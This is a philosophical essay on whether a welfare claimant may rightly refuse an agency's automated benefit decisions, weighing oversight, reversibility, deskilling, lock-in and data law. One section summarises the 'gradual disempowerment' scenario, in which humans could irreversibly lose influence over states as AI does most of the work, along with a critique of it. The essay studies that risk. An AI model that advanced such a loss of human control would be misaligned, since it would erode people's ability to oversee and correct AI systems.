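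An outside inspector can fill some of the gap. The IMA, a public body that monitors the rights of EU citizens and some other Europeans in Britain after Brexit, investigated whether the model discriminated by nationality. The department showed the IMA classified information and let it visit. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that nationality isn't a risk factor in the model and that the safeguards are effective, so the IMA took no further action.

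Claimants can't check what the IMA saw, but they know that it looked and was satisfied. Airline passengers similarly rely on safety inspections without reading the engineers' notes. So an independent inspection can count as evidence available to Dana, even if its details are secret.

How much it should reassure her depends on what the inspectors examined. The IMA was concerned with the rights of European citizens, so its findings give a disabled British claimant very little evidence about how the model treats disabled people. And Amsterdam found that leaving nationality out of a model doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

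### Whether people catch the system's mistakes

The British department describes human decision-making as its "ultimate safeguard". The model can't refuse an advance, but it refers risky requests to officials, who look at the evidence and decide.

This works only if the officials disagree with the model when it is wrong. People may accept a computer's suggestions too readily, which researchers call automation bias. The department tries to prevent this by mixing the model's referrals with randomly chosen requests. It doesn't show officials a risk rating or tell them whether the model picked the case, so they have to judge each request for themselves.

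Dana's agency would find this hard to copy. Its AI system produces a finished decision, such as an order to repay $340, and a reviewer who sees that figure before opening the file already knows the system's answer. The agency could hide the figure and have the reviewer calculate the debt from scratch, but doing so for every case would bring back the work it wanted to avoid.

We also can't tell from the British figures how many of the model's mistakes officials catch. The Department for Work and Pensions counts a referral as correct if an official then refuses the advance, even if the claimant was honest. In a letter to Parliament, the department said that officials had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, saving less than £5 million. This shows that officials acted on the referrals, but some of those rejections may have been wrong.

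There is some evidence from Amsterdam that people can correct a bad first screening. According to a city welfare adviser's figures, investigators found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they looked into. But caseworkers, not an algorithm, had usually flagged those cases. The applicants also had to go through an investigation before being cleared, which could delay much-needed payments.

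An agency could test its reviewers more directly by planting files with known mistakes among their ordinary cases and counting how many they correct. In a fault year, Dana's agency would have 600,000 wrong decisions. Reviewers would have to catch five in six to bring that down to the officials' 100,000. If they caught half, 300,000 would remain.

They would also need enough time. Spending five minutes on each of a million decisions would take about 83,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for more than fifty people. If the agency employed ten, they would have less than a minute per case. The agency could truthfully tell Dana that a person looks at every decision, but she would still need to know how many of the planted mistakes those people had found.

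## Whether doubts about reversibility make refusal reasonable

Suppose the agency answers every question about reliability. It publishes its tests, lets inspectors in and shows that its reviewers catch planted mistakes. Dana might still refuse because the arrangement lasts for the rest of her life, though she might accept the AI system for a year.

Joe doesn't have to worry about reversibility. Estlund doesn't say when the flight attendant's authority runs out, but he bases Joe's duty to accept it partly on her ability to guide people "under urgent circumstances", and those end once the rescuers have taken over. If she told Joe to run an errand for her a week later, he would have no duty to obey. Accepting her authority takes up only an afternoon, which is part of why refusing seems so clearly wrong, so it is harder to draw conclusions from his case about an authority that lasts for decades.

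Dana has more reason to worry about whether anyone could end the arrangement if it went badly than about how long it would last. Anyone who lives under a fallible authority for long enough will probably suffer from one of its mistakes. If the agency reviews her claim once a year for thirty years and the AI system gets 5% of cases wrong, she has about a 79% chance of at least one wrong decision, assuming the errors are independent. With officials who get 10% wrong, the chance is about 96%.

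### Room to change one's mind

Estlund makes an argument about time, although it concerns political justification and not the duty to consent. He lets a merely possible objection defeat a justification that everyone actually accepts because, if only present acceptance mattered, we would tie people too closely to the views they happen to hold now. A contract for a car or a house can reasonably hold someone to what he agreed to at the time, but Estlund sees no good reason to hold a middle-aged citizen to a justification he accepted in college.

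A consent theorist could reply that if the citizen changes his mind, the policy stops being justified on that day. Estlund thinks this isn't enough for a policy that will last. His "space to change" argument is that such a policy isn't justified today if the citizen has reason to fear that a reasonable change in his views would leave it unjustified tomorrow.

At 25, Dana might have a steady salary and good health, and like the idea of a decision within a day. At 50, she might have an intermittent illness that she could explain to a person in five minutes but that fits none of the boxes on the form. She could then reasonably want a person to judge her claim. It would be odd for the agency to reply that she had settled the matter at 25.

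Still, the argument allows a permanent policy if no qualified point of view could reject its justification. A constitution that bans slavery permanently leaves no space for people to change their minds about it, and nobody with a qualified point of view needs that space. So Dana can't rely on the system's permanence alone, and has to describe a reasonable change of mind that would make the agency's justification fail.

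The argument also suggests that short arrangements are easier to justify, though Estlund doesn't draw this conclusion. He tests a policy against every possible qualified objection, however long the policy will last. He does so because people's views change, but few people's views change much in six months. Someone could therefore think that actual agreement is enough for a short trial and still agree with him about permanent systems.

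Automating Dana's benefits could be harder to reverse than an ordinary law, even one that has lasted for decades. A citizen who turns against a tax can campaign for its repeal, and if she wins, the state stops collecting it. Repealing the statute that automated Dana's benefits would achieve less if nobody at the agency still knew how to decide a claim.

### Agreeing to something for ever

Dana could also appeal to the moderate view, which treats even sincere consent to slavery as null. If accepting AI delegation for ever were enough like selling oneself into slavery, Dana's consent would be null too, and step 2 of the agency's symmetry argument would fail. The agency can't avoid this objection by switching to the hardline view, because the symmetry argument relies on the moderate one.

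Permanence seems to be part of what is wrong with a slavery contract. John Stuart Mill argued that a man who sells himself gives up all future use of his freedom in a single act. We normally respect people's choices because their freedom matters, which is a poor reason to respect a choice that destroys that freedom.

However, many permanent choices are valid. People sell land that has been in the family for centuries, and they donate kidneys. A contract to be someone's slave for only a week would probably be void too. The master's unlimited power seems to matter at least as much as its duration.

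Accepting a system for life would be more like joining a pension scheme than becoming a slave if the system only decides benefits. A court could overturn its decisions, and the legislature could abolish it.

The resemblance would be closer if AI systems decided benefits, taxes, school places, policing, criminal trials and all the appeals, under a constitutional clause that no later legislature could amend. Each system might be as narrow as Dana's, but together they would cover most of what a state can do to a person, and nobody could release anyone from them. A moderate would have good reason to treat consent to this arrangement as null, and then couldn't use normative consent to bind the people who refused it.

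The moderate view leaves open exactly where between these cases consent becomes null. Estlund says only that the conditions that nullify sincere consent might have various moral bases. But the agency can at least move its system towards the harmless end by limiting what the system decides and keeping a way to remove it.

Another difficulty is that normative consent protects people who aren't born yet less than it appears to. It binds each generation only if it would be wrong for that generation to refuse, which seems to respect John Locke's view that parents can't bind their children by their own agreements. But an earlier generation can change what would happen if a later one refused, and so can affect whether refusing would be wrong.

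### What waiting is worth

Someone who is unsure about a system can often learn more by waiting, and a permanent choice gives up that chance. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this problem for the development of natural areas in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A company that leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but it can't restore a valley it has already flooded. Arrow and Fisher showed that when better information is coming, this difference counts against the irreversible choice, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

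The following figures are invented. The AI system has a 90% chance of being sound, in which case it does 10 more units of good a year than the officials. Otherwise it does 60 units of harm a year. The agency is planning for ten years, and a year's evidence would show whether the system is sound.

| Choice | If sound | If unsound | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the officials for all ten years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
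| Adopt the system permanently now | +100 | −600 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30 |
| Wait a year, then decide | +90 | 0 | 0.9 × 90 = 81 |
| Adopt now, with the power to cancel after a year | +100 | −60 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 60 = 84 |

If the agency compared only the first two rows, it could tell Dana that the public would lose 30 units if she and everyone else refused. But if their refusal led the agency to wait a year, the public would gain 51 units. Dana can hardly be wrong to refuse the permanent version when a better one is available.

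Her doubt doesn't excuse refusing the cancellable version in the same way. The system still has a 10% chance of being unsound, but it can now cause at most 60 units of harm, and rejecting it for all ten years would give up an expected 84 units. If the good at stake is serious enough to make refusing wrong, this refusal would be hard to defend on grounds of risk. Asking the agency to wait a year would be easier to defend, because it would lose only 3 units.

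These results depend on how likely the system is to be unsound. If that chance is *q*, permanent adoption is worth 100 − 700*q*, waiting is worth 90 − 90*q*, and cancellable adoption is worth 100 − 160*q*. Permanent adoption beats waiting only if *q* is below about 1.6%, while cancellable adoption beats waiting as long as *q* is below about 14%.

Waiting is useful only if the agency learns something from it. If a year passes without new evidence, the agency faces the same choice with nine years left, and permanent adoption is worth 27 instead of 30. So Dana can't reasonably ask for one delay after another. She could ask the agency to run the system alongside its officials for a year without acting on the results, or to study another agency that already uses it.

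A one-year trial may also be too short to reveal a hidden fault. If the fault appears in one year out of twenty, 95% of one-year trials will miss it. The agency would need to keep its power to cancel long after the trial ends.

The power to cancel must also work quickly. Each extra year an unsound system stays in use adds 60 units of harm, which lowers the expected value by 6. If the agency needs six months to bring the officials back, the cancellable version is worth 81, no more than waiting, and if it needs longer, waiting would have been better.

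### What makes it hard to go back

People who rely on AI can get worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) covers four centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

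These were experienced doctors, so the drop is worrying. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would have recovered their skills after a few months without AI. Deciding benefit claims is different work, so officials might lose their skills more slowly or more quickly.

In a later experiment on acquiring skills, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without it averaged 67%. We can't tell from one short task how people develop over a career. Still, an agency should worry about officials failing to acquire skills as well as forgetting them, because its experienced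 officials will eventually retire and their replacements may never have decided a difficult case on their own.

The loss of skill can begin before the AI system arrives. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which the expectation that AI will take over a task gives firms less reason to train workers for it and workers less reason to learn it. Less training makes automation more attractive, which further discourages training.

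Suppose Dana's agency announces that it will automate in three years. Good applicants then go elsewhere, the agency cancels its training courses, and the officials' error rate rises from 10% to 14%. The AI system's error rate is still 5%, so it now looks even better by comparison. To judge whether refusing is wrong, we should compare the system with the officials the agency would have had without the announcement.

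Dependence on a supplier also makes going back harder. Suppose an agency decides a million cases a year, and each decision costs $300 when an official makes it and $10 when it is automated. Automation saves the agency $290 million a year. Once the officials have gone, the supplier can raise its price to $200 and the agency will probably stay, because it still saves $100 a case and has no staff to return to. The yearly saving falls to $100 million, and the other $190 million, which might have helped claimants, goes to the supplier. The agency could reduce this risk by owning its rules and records in a form another supplier could use.

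### Whether people could lose control for good

Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about the state as a whole rather than one agency. They argue that states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. Elections are the most visible way for people to influence the state, but this dependence may matter more. It weakens if AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens.

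This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Each government automates because the software is cheaper and more consistent, or because a rival state is doing the same. Elections continue, but politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Oversight boards need other AI systems to understand the ones they are supposed to oversee. Kulveit and colleagues think that changes like these, together with similar ones in the economy and culture, could lead to an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence.

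They also explain why people might notice the problem and still fail to fix it. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This protects people from poverty, but it moves the problem from the economy to the government, because people now depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depends on them for taxes.

A benefits agency already has some of this one-sided power, since claimants have very little to bargain with when the AI system doesn't need their help.

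Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios leave out opposition. He says they include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious resistance. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. How people respond to AI depends on what they think it means for them, and they may organize against it. Jedlička therefore expects AI's path to branch, and perhaps to reverse.

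This criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether the state, the economy and culture could keep one another in check, and give reasons why these checks might fail. But they describe the pressures on each side without estimating their strength. They propose ways to measure human influence, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Until someone has such measurements, it is hard to tell how far the process has gone or whether it has begun to reverse.

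Historical examples are also inconclusive. Jedlička points out that people have shaped earlier technologies, including weapons, and been shaped by them. But armies needed soldiers to use those weapons, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove the need for people. Amsterdam did drop its welfare model, but it still had caseworkers who could take over.

The agency might reply that its own system makes hardly any difference to humanity's future. That is true, but the agency can't rely on it while also telling Dana that one refusal in a million matters because everyone should do a fair share. If people can have a duty to make a small contribution to a common good, they can also have a reason to refuse to add slightly to a common danger. Dana would have to show that systems like this one are dangerous in combination, and there is still little evidence of that.

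Even if normative consent binds the claimant to pay the $340 repayment order, she can still collect signatures against the automated system and vote against the people who introduced it. But if claimants have little else to bargain with, refusing to pay may be one of their few ways to put pressure on the agency, and a duty to obey would take that away.

### When dependence creates a duty

Suppose the agency adopted the system six years ago without a statute and ignored reasonable objections. The adoption was never justified. But the last official left four years ago, so if the agency switched the system off tomorrow, a million people would wait for decisions while it hired and trained new staff. It looks wrong to insist on a shutdown now. If wrongful refusals of authority are null, Dana might come under the authority of a system that the agency should never have adopted.

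Judging Dana's refusal as if the agency had asked before the switch prevents the agency from creating such a duty on purpose. Estlund imagines people who don't yet have a state for a related reason. Where a state already exists, people may comply partly because they believe it has authority. He warns that an argument for authority must not rely on the assurance this belief creates. That would be a "fragile kind of bootstrapping", which would collapse once people realized that nothing else supported the belief.

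The agency's argument is similarly circular. The officials left because everyone assumed the AI system would stay, and now the system has to stay because the officials have left. But a belief in authority might disappear when people examine it, whereas claimants who can't pay their rent would still need the system after learning that its adoption was unjustified.

So their dependence probably creates a duty, but it may not be a duty to accept the system's authority. Imagine a farmer illegally dams a river and, over the next ten years, families build houses on the dry land below. Even the neighbours who were right to oppose the dam may not blow it up now, but the farmer hasn't gained the authority to give them orders.

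Dana may similarly have a duty not to sabotage a system that other people need. This duty comes directly from the harm sabotage would do, and it would end once claimants had another way to get their money. It doesn't explain why she would have to pay the extra $40, since nobody will go hungry if she waits for an appeal.

If the agency needs two years to rebuild a human service and can't keep payments going unless people obey the system, it might be wrong for Dana to refuse the system's authority for those two years, though it wouldn't be wrong for her to refuse permanent authority. If the agency makes no effort to rebuild, it can't keep asking for another two years, because it is now causing the need it uses to justify that authority.

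This answer becomes less convincing as time passes. Suppose the switch happened sixty years ago and everyone who made the decision is dead. It seems artificial to judge today's claimants by an offer the agency could have made to their grandparents. Many states also began with conquest or fraud, and if an unjust beginning ruled out authority forever, few states could have any.

An unjustified adoption could perhaps be put right later if the public studied how the system had performed, debated it and voted to keep it. But the vote would give the system the support it lacked at the start only if people had a real alternative, and they would not have one if the only other choice was to stop paying benefits.

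### Trial periods, expiry dates and retained staff

A trial period is the simplest way to preserve that chance. In the calculation above, cancelling an unsound system after a year cuts its harm from 600 units to 60. But the officials have to stay during the trial. If the agency dismisses them in the second month, it has adopted the system permanently, even if it still calls the arrangement a trial.

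An expiry date protects people for longer. A statute might end the system's legal authority after five years unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then have to win a vote to keep the system, instead of opponents having to win one to remove it. Estlund thinks people should have room to change their minds, and an expiry date also gives them some of that room. However, if the officials have gone by year five, legislators will renew the system almost regardless of its faults, so they should review it while the agency can still replace it.

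The agency could keep some of its staff for this reason. Suppose each experienced official can train four new ones in six months. If the agency keeps a fifth of its officials, it can return to full strength in six months, which is just fast enough to make the power to cancel worth as much as waiting. If it keeps only a twentieth, it reaches a quarter of full strength after six months and needs about a year to recover fully.

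Keeping a fifth of the officials to decide 200,000 cases a year at $300 each would cost the agency $58 million of its $290 million saving. It could save more by paying a few of them to sit in reserve, but the colonoscopy study gives reason to doubt that they would keep their skills. They need real cases, preferably including some that the agency picks at random, so that they practise on the full range of claims.

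In an emergency such as an earthquake, the agency may have no staff to retain, and it could hardly run two systems while families waited for food. An expiry date would then be the most useful protection. Refusing a time slot at the payment centre would be wrong during the crisis, but that would not entitle the agency to keep assigning slots once its offices have reopened.

These protections let the public change course, but Dana would need an opt-out to leave while everyone else stays. Either kind of exit can exist without the other. A legislature could abolish a system that no individual may refuse, or let people opt out of one that has become too important to shut down.

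### What the law lets people refuse

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right that sounds like Dana's refusal. They have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a repayment order would.

Article 22 has broad exceptions, though. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorizes them and protects the person's rights. A benefits agency would probably rely on the last exception. If Dana lived in the EU, the legislature could therefore take away her right to refuse by passing a statute with suitable safeguards.

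An agency might not avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the AI system recommends. In December 2023, in a case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to make a loan.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organizations may make these decisions. The proposal would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. That would matter more to someone applying for a loan than to Dana, whose benefits come from a statute rather than a contract.

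Britain has loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organizations to automate most decisions that significantly affect people, as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Those limits could affect decisions about disability benefits.

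The British safeguards mostly help people after the system has decided. Dana would get the repayment order first and could then ask for a person to review it. This is valuable, but closer to a right of appeal than to a right to refuse. An agency that wanted to offer claimants a choice beforehand would have to go beyond what the Act requires.

The law also doesn't determine whether refusing is wrong. People can have a legal right to do something they shouldn't, such as insisting on an official's time for a trivial reason. And a person may have good reasons to object to a system even if the legislature doesn't let her opt out of it.

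### What an opt-out costs

Suppose Dana's agency lets claimants choose an official, and 50,000 of them do so each year. Each of these decisions costs $290 more than an automated one, so the agency gives up $14.5 million, or 5% of the $290 million it would save by automating everything. Deciding these cases also keeps some of the officials in practice, so the agency gets part of its insurance against an unsound system at no extra cost.

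The real cost could be higher because a small human service still needs offices, managers and training. If these raised the cost of an official's decision to $600, the agency would give up $29.5 million. At their usual 10% error rate, the officials would also get 5,000 of the 50,000 cases wrong, compared with 2,500 for the AI system. The people who opted out would be harmed by many of the extra mistakes, though other people would pay for any benefits the officials awarded by mistake.

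Even $14.5 million matters to an agency that helps poor people, because it would pay for about 48,000 hardship grants of $300. If most people who opted out did so because they disliked the new logo, the others could fairly complain.

But the agency can't easily find out who has a good reason. Dana's refusal would cost it $290. Having an official spend a morning interviewing her and checking what she said could cost as much as having the official decide her claim. The agency would also have to judge whether someone's distrust was reasonable, and it would have an obvious interest in finding it unreasonable. So it makes more sense to accept every refusal, even though some will be wrong.

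Even if the agency accepts refusals, some claimants who stay with the AI system may not have consented. Many won't read the notice that offers them an official. Others will see that the AI system takes a day while the officials take eight months. Someone with no savings can't wait that long, however strongly she objects. If the agency wants to treat her decision to stay as a free choice, it has to make the human service fast enough for her to use.
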